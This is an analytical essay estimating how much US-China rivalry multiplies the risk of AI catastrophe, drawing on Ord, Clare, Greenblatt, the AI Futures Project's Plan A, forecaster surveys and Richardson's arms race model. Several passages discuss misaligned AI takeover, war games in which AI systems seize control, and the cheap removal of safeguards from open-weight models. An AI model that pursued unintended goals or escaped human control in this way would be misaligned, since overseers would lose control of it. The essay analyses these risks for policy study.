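# How Much Great Power Competition Multiplies the Risk of AI Catastrophe

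## What a risk multiplier is and what it compares

Great power competition is rivalry for power and security between the strongest states. In artificial intelligence (AI), this mainly means the United States and China. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, treats AI as a contest between the two countries with the global balance of power at stake. Many people who work on AI risk think this contest makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe here means mass death on a global scale or permanent loss of human control.

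A risk multiplier is the probability of an AI catastrophe with great power competition, divided by the baseline risk, which is the probability in a stated comparison world without that competition. A multiplier of 1 means that competition makes no difference, 3 means that it triples the risk, and 0.5 means that it halves it. Published estimates of the multiplier differ widely, and two people who agree about competition can still give very different estimates because they divide by different baselines.

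### Three channels: accident, misuse and war

An accident is a catastrophe nobody intended, including loss of control over an AI system. Rivalry could make one more likely because a state that expects its rival to benefit from any delay has a reason to test less and deploy sooner. *Great power conflict*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points to a Cold War precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing such weapons for decades to gain a military advantage. Its facilities accidentally released biological agents, and dozens of people died.

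In a misuse catastrophe, people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Rivalry could raise this risk by spreading dangerous tools. Chinese developers often publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that Beijing backs this practice to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. It adds that a user can strip the safeguards from one such model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. But companies also publish models to win customers, so some of this spread would happen without rivalry between states.

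War is the third channel. It counts towards AI risk only to the extent that AI helps start a war or makes it deadlier. AI could help start a war by shifting the balance of power, or by shortening the time leaders have to decide what an ambiguous event means. That time can already be short. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 reconnaissance pilot got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect him, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to ask whether the flight was a provocation. Outside a crisis, the same navigation error would probably have led to a diplomatic complaint.

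Other reports divide the subject differently. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, written for philanthropists, groups seven effects of competition under war, accidents and the proliferation of dangerous technology. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. It has no separate category for war between states. That is reasonable for a survey of what AI systems can do, but an estimate of the effect of state rivalry has to include war. The channels also overlap, because an accident can start a war and states at war can rush untested systems into use. Anyone who adds up the channels has to assign each such case to only one of them to avoid counting the same catastrophe twice.

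### The rivals and the distance between them

Companies rather than governments build the leading AI systems. In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the main competitors at the frontier, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). China has dozens of developers with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Alibaba and ByteDance. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Both governments support their companies with subsidies and testing institutes, and the United States also controls exports of advanced chips.

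The two states may not be competing for the same thing. Chan testified to the House select committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across manufacturing, health care, research and public services, not to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can. He added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack.

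The size of the gap between the leading developers depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research institute that merges many benchmarks into one index, found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Business Today (2026), reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

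The two findings conflict less than they appear to. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, a difference of about 5%. Both were released in December 2025. But OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8, so DeepSeek was still more than seven months behind. A small percentage difference on this scale can correspond to many months. Time is the more useful measure here because a developer could use a lead of several months for extra testing before a rival catches up.

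Several tests from 2026 show the gap in months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that Z.ai's June 2026 model, GLM-5.2, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. In May, CAISI had judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the best open-weight model lagged by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for 2025 models.

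Single results can mislead in either direction. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the best American models in one set of front-end coding tests, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In a test on 41 real software flaws, the American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

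In November the House Committee on Homeland Security declared that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Its main example is Z.ai's newest open-weight model. An American developer found that it was about as good at building cyberattacks as a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on a broader set of tests. Both figures put the lead at around half a year, and the dispute is mostly about whether that is safe. The gap could widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that chip controls may push Chinese models as much as nine months behind. For late 2026, about six months is a fair central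 estimate, with a range of roughly four to eight depending on the task.

### Four comparison worlds

"Without great power competition" can describe very different worlds. The table lists four of them, each with a baseline risk to compare with an assumed 30% risk in the actual world. All of these percentages are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Comparison world | What it removes | What remains | Invented baseline risk | Multiplier |
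|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single developer | All racing, by states and by companies | Technical difficulty; abuse of power by the sole developer | 10% | 3 |
| Commercial competition without state rivalry | The security motive of governments | Companies racing for customers and investors | 20% | 1.5 |
| A verified US-China agreement | Unrestrained development in both countries | Cheating, other states, rivalry in other fields | 5% | 6 |
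| A century without great power war | War between the strongest states | Tension, arms build-up, hurried development | 25% | 1.2 |

Commercial competition without state rivalry is the baseline that fits the definition of the multiplier most closely, because it removes only the rivalry between states. If companies would cut the same corners anyway to gain market share, the multiplier measured against this baseline is small, even if the race as a whole is very dangerous.

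Using a world with a single AI developer as the baseline makes the thought experiment simpler but less realistic. This baseline also removes commercial rivalry, so a multiplier measured against it attributes to states the pressure that companies produce. The baseline risk is not necessarily low either, because a sole developer has no competitor to expose its mistakes and could use its position to take power for itself.

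Unlike the other worlds, the verified agreement adds limits on AI development. Both governments accept these limits, and each can check that the other complies. The limits would slow the race among American companies as well as the one between the two states, so the baseline risk may be lower than if China and the United States had never been rivals. A multiplier calculated against this world measures the harm from failing to cooperate, which can be much larger than the harm from hostility.

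A century without great power war would remove the AI risk that comes through war, but perhaps little else. The superpowers never fought each other directly during the Cold War, yet the number of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, according to 80,000 Hours. Peace may also come about because the great powers get along, in which case they would develop AI less hurriedly too. Someone who imagines a friendly century therefore has a lower baseline risk in mind than someone who imagines an armed peace.

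### Ratios of probability, odds and hazard

Even after we fix the comparison world, "ten times as risky" can mean at least three things. Suppose the baseline risk is 5% and rivalry raises it to 50%.

The ratio of probabilities is 50 divided by 5, which is 10. This is the multiplier as defined above.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. At 5% the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. At 50% they are 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 19.

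The hazard is the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard *H* is the hazard added up over a period. If the probability of a catastrophe in that period is *p*, then *H* = −ln(1 − *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 5% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.051, and a probability of 50% corresponds to 0.693, which is about 13.5 times as large.

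When the risks are small, the three ratios are nearly equal. For a rise from 0.1% to 1%, they all lie between 10 and 10.1. They diverge as the risk grows because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while odds and cumulative hazard have no upper limit. The multiplier therefore has a ceiling of 1 divided by the baseline risk. With a baseline risk of 20%, the multiplier cannot exceed 5, even if rivalry makes catastrophe certain. The next table shows the ceiling for four baselines and how each baseline changes when rivalry raises the cumulative hazard tenfold.

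| Baseline risk | Highest possible multiplier | Risk after a tenfold rise in hazard | Resulting multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9.6% | 9.6 |
| 5% | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| 20% | 5 | 89% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 99.9% | 2.0 |

Rivalry has the same effect on the underlying danger in every row, yet the multiplier falls from almost 10 to 2. Someone who thinks AI would probably end in disaster even without rivalry must therefore report a small multiplier, even if they think rivalry is harmful. The ceiling is also useful for checking whether estimates are consistent. For example, a present risk of 30% and a multiplier of 10 imply a baseline risk of 3%, so anyone who gives those estimates should be ready to explain why AI would be so safe without rivalry.

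The length of the period matters for the same reason. If the hazard is a constant 0.1% a year without rivalry and 1% a year with it, the multiplier is 9.6 over ten years, 6.6 over a century and 2.5 over five centuries. It falls because, given enough time, the catastrophe becomes likely with or without rivalry.

A multiplier also leaves out the absolute size of the change. A rise from 0.1% to 1% and a rise from 5% to 50% both have a multiplier of 10, but the first adds 0.9 percentage points and the second adds 45.

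### Why correlation is not enough

The risk multiplier compares the risk of AI catastrophe in the actual world with the risk in a world without great power rivalry, where everything else is the same except what rivalry itself changes. 80,000 Hours asks a different but useful question, which is how much more readers would worry about the coming decades if they knew that an imaginary "tension metre" for international relations would read high. Most people would worry a good deal more, but that increase is not the multiplier, because high tension is also evidence of whatever caused it, and some of those causes may be dangerous in themselves.

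A new technology of great military value is likely to attract rivals. It is also likely to go wrong often, because nobody yet understands it well. Rivalry and accidents would then occur together even if rivalry caused none of the accidents. Sometimes accidents worsen rivalry, as when the lost U-2 made a tense week worse. Where rivalry does cause accidents, it may do so by increasing the number of weapons. Crews have more chances to make a mistake with 64,000 warheads than with 300, even if they handle each one with the same care, and more spending on safety per weapon would only partly undo this effect. Better evidence would come from cases in which rivalry rose or fell while the technology stayed much the same.

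The multiplier could in principle be below 1, meaning that competition reduces the risk. Founders Pledge think that more intense competition probably raises the risk along most of the pathways they studied, but they are unsure whether some effects raise or lower it. Competition might help by encouraging defensive research. A government that fears a rival's cyberattacks has a strong reason to repair its own software and examine the rival's models closely, and the British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after its release. It is hard to say how much of that work they would have done if there were less competition.

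Competition might also help by keeping policies varied. If two powers regulate AI in different ways, one mistaken policy does not bind the whole world, and each can learn from the other's failures. Gul makes a related point about Chinese industry, which has no single point of failure because other companies stay at the frontier if one or two stumble. But that argument is about competitiveness, and having more developers can increase the risk of a catastrophe. If each developer has an independent 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the risk is 2% with one developer and 9.6% with five. Variety lowers the risk only if the other developers and governments can contain the damage when one fails.

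## Published estimates of how much rivalry adds

Published judgments about great power competition imply multipliers from about 1.1 to about 11. Most of the sources give risks rather than multipliers, so the multiplier has to be calculated by dividing one of a source's figures by another. The low multipliers come from people who asked how much safer a century without great power war would be, and the high ones come from people who imagined governments cooperating to slow AI down.

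### A century without great power war

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that humanity faces a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. This figure covers human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential from any source, including pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. He estimated that about a tenth of this risk would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight each other during that time. The risk would fall from 16.7% to 15%, so the possibility of great power war multiplies it by about 1.1.

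The multiplier for AI alone could be somewhat higher. If AI made up half of the total risk and the whole reduction fell on AI, the risk from AI would drop from 8.3% to 6.7%, a multiplier of 1.25. But part of the one-tenth reduction Ord estimates may reflect the friendlier relations of a peaceful century rather than the absence of fighting.

Stephen Clare, who wrote the Founders Pledge report on great power competition, published a more detailed estimate in 2022. He put the chance of an existential disaster due to great power war before 2100 at 1% to 2%. He thought a serious direct conflict between great powers was about 35% likely in that period, and a war deadlier than the Second World War about 10% likely.

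Clare's model consists of chains of events. He estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones, then multiplied the probabilities. In one chain, the winner of a war sets up a global totalitarian government (1%), which then becomes permanent (another 1%), so the chance of this outcome is one in 10,000 even if a war occurs. Another chain involves nuclear weapons and nuclear winter. But more than 99% of the total risk comes from the chain involving new military technology, which Clare calculated twice, for a century with a great power war and for a century without one.

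| Step | Without a great power war | With a great power war |
|---|---|---|
| States invent transformative military technology | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| They deploy it | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Its use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

If we take the midpoints of the ranges, and 50% for the first step, the risk is 0.66% without a great power war and 3.19% with one. A 35% chance of war then gives an average risk of 1.55% for the century, about 2.3 times the risk if war were certain not to happen.

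This ratio is well above Ord's 1.1, but their estimates broadly agree, and Clare noted that his total fits Ord's. The ratios differ because Ord divided by existential risk from all causes, and he thought most of that risk would remain without a war. Clare's chain in the table covers only new military technology, where war makes a large difference. Neither ratio is specific to AI, since Ord's covers all causes and Clare's includes other technologies such as directed-energy weapons and biotechnology. Clare's ranges are also very wide, and he expected some of his probabilities to change by a factor of ten with further research.

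For AI, the model's most important omission is tension that never leads to war. Clare thought such tension could hamper cooperation against other dangers and speed up the development of risky weapons, but he was too unsure of its overall effect to include it. Some of the academics he consulted disliked the model partly because of this omission and partly because it lacks feedback loops, such as new weapons raising tension. A company can lose control of an AI system while racing in peacetime, so Clare's figure leaves out much of the risk that rivalry adds through accidents. If accidents are the main way rivalry adds risk, the true multiplier could be far from 2.3.

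### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, focused on accidents. He estimated the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. He described five plans, ordered from the most political will and time for safety work to the least.

| Plan | Who supports safety work | Time or resources for it |
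|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

The risk of takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Compared with Plan A, Plan E has 10.7 times the probability of takeover, about 40 times the odds, and about 19 times the cumulative hazard.

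The 10.7 figure reflects more than rivalry between states, because only Plan A needs the great powers to cooperate. Plans B to E are all compatible with fierce competition between the United States and China, and Greenblatt doesn't describe the two countries as more hostile in Plan E than in Plan B. From B to E, people in America care less about safety and have less time to work on it. Greenblatt recommended putting most effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter more than diplomats.

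Plan E also describes the present poorly, because the leading companies do employ safety researchers and test their models. If the risk in the actual world were 40% (an invented figure), the multiplier relative to Plan A would be 5.7.

Rivalry can itself weaken political will, and any such effect belongs in the multiplier. A company that expects a Chinese competitor to catch up within months will hesitate to spend those months on safety, and a government that fears losing will hesitate to make it do so. Even a careful company can slow down for only a limited time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which explains a similar Plan C, assumes a responsible leader willing to slow down for several months. That leader could not slow down for several years without losing its lead.

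To isolate the effect of rivalry, we would need to compare risk estimates for the same company, with the same concern for safety, with and without a Chinese rival about six months behind. We can't get that comparison from the gap between Plans A and E.

### The deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper.

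In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal would work between governments that do not trust each other. They would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, and move almost all chips to data centres that both countries can inspect. The AI Futures Project expects this tracing to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

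In an interview recorded in late July, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo described four principles behind the deal:

- **Buying time.** The countries ban an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves ever faster. Progress continues at a pace closer to that of recent decades.
- **Openness about research.** Companies publish how they train their most powerful models, although conversations with customers stay private.
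- **Wide access.** Several companies in several countries reach a similar level, so nobody has an overwhelming lead.
- **Reversibility.** If the deal fails, the countries destroy the computing power they have added since it began. One way to make this possible is to build the new American data centres in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada.

Each government would still regulate its own companies. In the scenario, the two countries sign the agreement in 2029 and stop new development for about six months while they install monitoring equipment. They pause again in the 2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

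Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% if governments carry out Plan A, and added that his colleagues have different answers. Under current conditions, he thinks AI systems will more likely than not turn against people. Dividing a risk of at least 50% by 15% gives a multiplier of at least 3.3. With a 15% baseline, the multiplier can't exceed 6.7, because the risk can't exceed 100%.

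The two risks cover slightly different outcomes. The higher figure is for loss of control, while "total catastrophe" could also include a permanent dictatorship or a world war. Adding those dangers to the risk under current conditions would raise the multiplier further above 3.3.

Some of this benefit has little to do with China. Kokotajlo says companies train their models on flawed data partly because they are racing each other, and Plan A would give them time to clean it up. He also now thinks the United States should regulate its own industry before it negotiates. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers build on American progress. If he is right, the United States could get part of the reduction from 50% to 15% while the rivalry continued.

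#### The odds that it happens and lasts

Kokotajlo and his coauthors gave odds of 5% to 20% that governments adopt Plan A or something like it. By early August he had changed his estimate, according to Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*. He said he was encouraged by a petition in which 1,000 employees of AI companies said that governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown internationally.

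He ranked the ways the deal could fail. The most likely is that regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, probably in the early years. The second is a breakdown between the countries, for example because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI. His other figures put a rough limit on how often he can expect such a breakdown. If the 15% includes deals that later collapse, and a collapse brings back a risk of at least 50%, then at most 30% of deals can collapse. The share could be higher if a failed deal leaves the world safer than no deal, which he considers possible because scientists would have learned more in the meantime.

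Precedents for how long such a deal would last are mixed. Alexander points out that the START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran survived barely two years. *Plan A* would have to hold for about ten years. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that AI systems could help enforce the deal but would be least able to do so at the start.

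Another danger is that a government signs a deal and then cheats by running a covert project. AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would succeed less than 10% of the time in its scenario, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader objected that a government might attempt it anyway, because signing the deal would slow its rival even if the covert project failed.

Tom Davidson, another AI risk researcher, raises a more serious objection. By the time a deal broke down, AI could be so important to both economies that neither government would dare destroy the new data centres. Companies would then resume the race with far more computing power than they had when it stopped. Davidson would rather restrict new computing power and let software improve. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative, though he prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent a better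 algorithm. If Davidson is right about the data centres, a failed deal could be more dangerous than no deal, and 15% may be too low.

The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to attempt something like Plan A, and they ended much better on average. But in roughly two of these, the countries restricted computing power without making research open. Safety research made little progress, a new US administration dropped the limits, and AI systems took over. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

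These games are useful for finding ways a plan could fail, but they are weak evidence about probabilities. In the standard games, the person playing the AI systems decides whether those systems are aligned, so the results depend heavily on what the players already believe.

### What a panel of forecasters estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. In May and June 2026 it asked them about the chance of an AI catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median answers of the experts:

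| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow-progress scenario, but in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The forecasts are conditional on the speed of progress, not on rivalry or a US-China deal, so the last column does not show how much great power competition multiplies the risk.

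It does help show how large such a multiplier could be if rivalry mattered only by speeding AI up. If, hypothetically, rivalry raised the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 60%, with slow progress the only alternative, the risk by 2100 would rise from 4.4% to 6.8%, a multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier would reach 5 only if progress were certain to be slow without rivalry and certain to be rapid with it. Rivalry could have a larger effect if it also made developers less careful at any given speed, or if it led to war.

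The forecasters said in their comments that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because smaller disasters might prompt protective laws first. The panel's definition leaves out a permanent loss of human control in which most people survive, so the same forecasters could give a higher estimate for catastrophe as Kokotajlo understands it. A panel could estimate the multiplier more directly by giving the risk with a verified deal, without one, and in a world where the two governments were never rivals.

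### Why the estimates disagree

The ratios look less contradictory side by side, because hardly any two of them compare the same things.

| Source | Outcome | Higher-risk world | Comparison world | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from any cause | The actual world | No great power war | 1.1 |
| Clare | Existential catastrophe from new military technology | The actual world | No great power war | 2.3 |
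| Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours | Loss of control, compared with total catastrophe | Current conditions | A US-China deal | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Rapid AI progress | Slow AI progress | 5 |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Almost no safety effort | Strong international cooperation | 10.7 |

Kokotajlo's ratio includes more than the effect of rivalry between states, because the deal also restrains companies. Kokotajlo puts the risk at 50% today and 15% under the deal. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the risk would be 40% in a world where companies compete but states do not, then state rivalry multiplies the risk by 1.25, and the lack of a common limit on companies multiplies it by another 2.7, for a total of 3.3. If we assume 20% instead, state rivalry multiplies the risk by 2.5. We can't tell from Kokotajlo's figures or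 Greenblatt's which assumption is closer.

People also disagree about how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. Suppose a catastrophe happens whenever the safety work takes longer than the time available, which is six months with rivalry and ten years with a deal. Let *m* be the probability that the work takes between six months and ten years, and *h* the probability that it takes longer than ten years or is impossible. The risk is *m* + *h* with rivalry and *h* with the deal, so rivalry multiplies the risk by 1 + *m*/*h*.

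On these assumptions, Kokotajlo's figures correspond to an *h* of 15% and an *m* of at least 35%. He thinks a few months would probably be too short, and that ten years could be enough if trustworthy AI systems did much of the research. He reports that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, expect humans to approve a misaligned system before trustworthy systems can do that work. For someone that pessimistic, *h* might be 60% and *m* 30%, which gives a multiplier of only 1.5. The multiplier is very high only for someone with the unusual combination of beliefs that months are usually too short and that ten years are almost always enough.

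The estimates probably also overstate how much a deal would reduce the risk. Governments that could negotiate Plan A, inspect each other's data centres and keep to the terms would be unusually competent and unusually worried about AI. They might handle the technology better even without the deal, so some of the low risk under Plan A comes from the kind of government that would choose it.

These five opinions are also not independent. Clare drew on Ord's work. The AI Futures Project uses nearly the same lettered plans as Greenblatt, and both assume that AI may soon be able to seize control from people. Their high ratios therefore confirm each other less than if they had started with different assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel drew on a wider group, and its median expert put the risk of mass death by 2100 at 10% even with rapid progress. Kokotajlo's figure for loss of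 control is at least five times as high.

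## Richardson's model of reciprocal build-up

If rivalry makes AI more dangerous partly by speeding up its development, estimating the risk multiplier requires estimating how much extra effort each state makes because of the other. The best-known model of reciprocal build-up comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began working on it while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) compares the model's place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics.

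### The two equations

Let *x* be state A's level of arms and *y* state B's. Richardson assumed that they change over time *t* like this:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two states add arms. The right-hand sides contain three kinds of coefficient:

- *k* and *l* are the reaction coefficients, which measure how strongly each state's build-up responds to its rival's level of arms. If *k* is 0.2 per year, 100 units of arms in B lead A to add 20 units a year.
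- *a* and *b* are the fatigue coefficients. The more arms a state already has, the more they cost to keep up, and the less it adds.
- *g* and *h* are grievances, meaning reasons to arm that do not depend on how many arms the rival has. They are negative if a state is content.

With positive grievances, disarmament alone does not last. If both states scrapped all their arms, *x* and *y* would be zero, but A would start adding arms again at rate *g* and B at rate *h*.

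At a balance point neither level changes, so both right-hand sides equal zero. A's equation then gives *x* = (*ky* + *g*)/*a*. Substituting this into B's equation and solving for *y*, then doing the same for *x*, gives:

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*lg* + *ah*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

The balance is stable if *ab* is greater than *kl*. Suppose A permanently adds one unit of arms for its own reasons. B eventually responds with *l*/*b* units, and A responds to those with *kl*/(*ab*) units. Each round is therefore *kl*/(*ab*) times the size of the last, so the build-up levels off if that ratio is less than 1 and grows without limit if it is more than 1. The exact solution gives the same condition, because any departure from the balance grows or shrinks at the rates ½[−(*a* + *b*) ± √((*a* − *b*)² + 4*kl*)], and both rates are negative only when *ab* > *kl*.

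A runaway arms race does not require hostile intentions. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that two contented states can still race if they react strongly enough to each other's arms. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggression is defensiveness.

### How much reaction adds

The effect of reaction is easiest to see when the two states are identical, so that *k* = *l*, *a* = *b* and *g* = *h*. Each side then settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*). If neither reacted to the other, each would settle at *g*/*a*. Dividing one by the other gives the effort multiplier:

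effort multiplier = 1/(1 − *k*/*a*)

The multiplier is 2 when *k*/*a* is 0.5 and 10 when *k*/*a* is 0.9, and it grows without limit as *k*/*a* approaches 1. But the closer *k*/*a* is to 1, the longer the two sides take to reach the balance, because they approach it at the rate *a* − *k*. The table assumes that *a* is 0.5 per year and that both states start at the level they would have chosen without reacting.

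| *k*/*a* | Effort multiplier after five years | Effort multiplier at the balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 20 |

At this pace, the very large multipliers take decades to appear. If the decisive period for AI lasts only a few years, the difference between a ratio of 0.9 and one of 0.95 hardly matters, even though the higher ratio doubles the effort at the balance. Faster adjustment would make large multipliers appear sooner. With *a* at 2 per year, a ratio of 0.9 gives an effort multiplier of 6.7 after five years.

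The formula holds grievances fixed, but some grievances are part of the rivalry itself, so it is a poor match for a world without great power competition. If ending the rivalry also halved *g*, then with *k*/*a* at 0.5 total effort would fall by a factor of four instead of two. For AI, however, *g* would also have to cover commercial motives such as winning customers, which would remain even if the two governments became friends.

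The result also depends on what each state reacts to. Richardson considered a variant in which each state responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, so that *ky* becomes *K*(*y* − *x*). This system is always stable. If the two states are identical, the gap is zero, each settles at *g*/*a*, and the effort multiplier is 1. Richardson thought the variant inadequate because arms races do occur, but it resembles a contest in which each side only wants to avoid falling behind. If each side wants to be ahead by an amount *c*, both settle at (*g* + *Kc*)/*a*. Effort is then higher than without rivalry, but it still doesn't grow without limit.

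### Richardson's fit to the years before 1914

In *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, Richardson (1938) tested his model on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He redefined *x* as threats minus co-operation, so that trade and travel between the alliances offset part of their arms. He gave both alliances the same reaction coefficient, *k*, and the same fatigue coefficient, *a*, because they were similar in size. Adding the two equations then shows that the yearly increase in the combined budget, plotted against the budget's size, should lie on a straight line with slope *k* − *a*.

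| Year | France and Russia (£ million) | Germany and Austria-Hungary (£ million) | Total (£ million) | Total above £195 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | 4.2 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 9.8 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 19.9 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 43.7 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 94.0 |

The four yearly increases were £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. Plotted against the combined budget, they lie very close to a line with a slope of 0.73 per year, which reaches zero at about £195 million. Richardson inferred that goodwill between the alliances would have just offset that much military spending. Actual spending in 1909 was slightly higher, and the excess then roughly doubled every year. A positive slope means that *k* is greater than *a*, so the balance was unstable. The fit surprised Richardson. Futility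 Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes him as writing that foreign politics in those years had "a rather machine-like quality", less predictable than the moon but more predictable than a young bachelor.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks because it uses only four points to estimate two numbers. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, warns that close fits are to be expected with so few observations. He also blames Richardson's crude methods for several questionable or mistaken conclusions.

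The line also does not prove that the alliances were reacting to each other, because it gives only the difference between *k* and *a*. As Smith explains, budgets can grow exponentially through purely domestic processes, such as pressure from the military and arms manufacturers, or because both sides are responding to a third country. Adding the budgets together also hides how differently the alliances behaved. From 1909 to 1911, France and Russia raised their spending by £12.5 million, while Germany and Austria-Hungary raised theirs by only £3.2 million. In 1913 alone, Germany and Austria-Hungary added £28.6 million. That could be a delayed reaction or a separate German decision, and the combined figures cannot show which.

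### What later tests found

Later researchers estimated each state's response separately, with more data and better statistics. Smith concludes that particular pairs of states provide only limited evidence of a stable relationship of Richardson's type. The results depend on choices such as the exchange rate used to compare budgets, so researchers can keep trying specifications until one confirms what they already believed.

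India and Pakistan are the best-supported example of an arms race. Their military spending between 1962 and 1997 fits a pattern of action and reaction, which seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. But Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2008), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, note that the apparent race disappears in an analysis based on how hostile the two countries were to each other. They add that many attempts to find a race between Greece and Turkey have been inconclusive, and that the evidence for the Cold War superpowers is ambiguous.

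Studies of many countries find stronger reactions, but mainly to neighbours. Collier and Hoeffler (2002), in *Military Expenditure*, used data for 161 countries from 1960 to 1999. When neighbours spent an extra percentage point of their national income on the military, a country spent about 0.6 points more itself. This figure corresponds to *k*/*a* in Richardson's symmetric case and gives an effort multiplier of 2.52.

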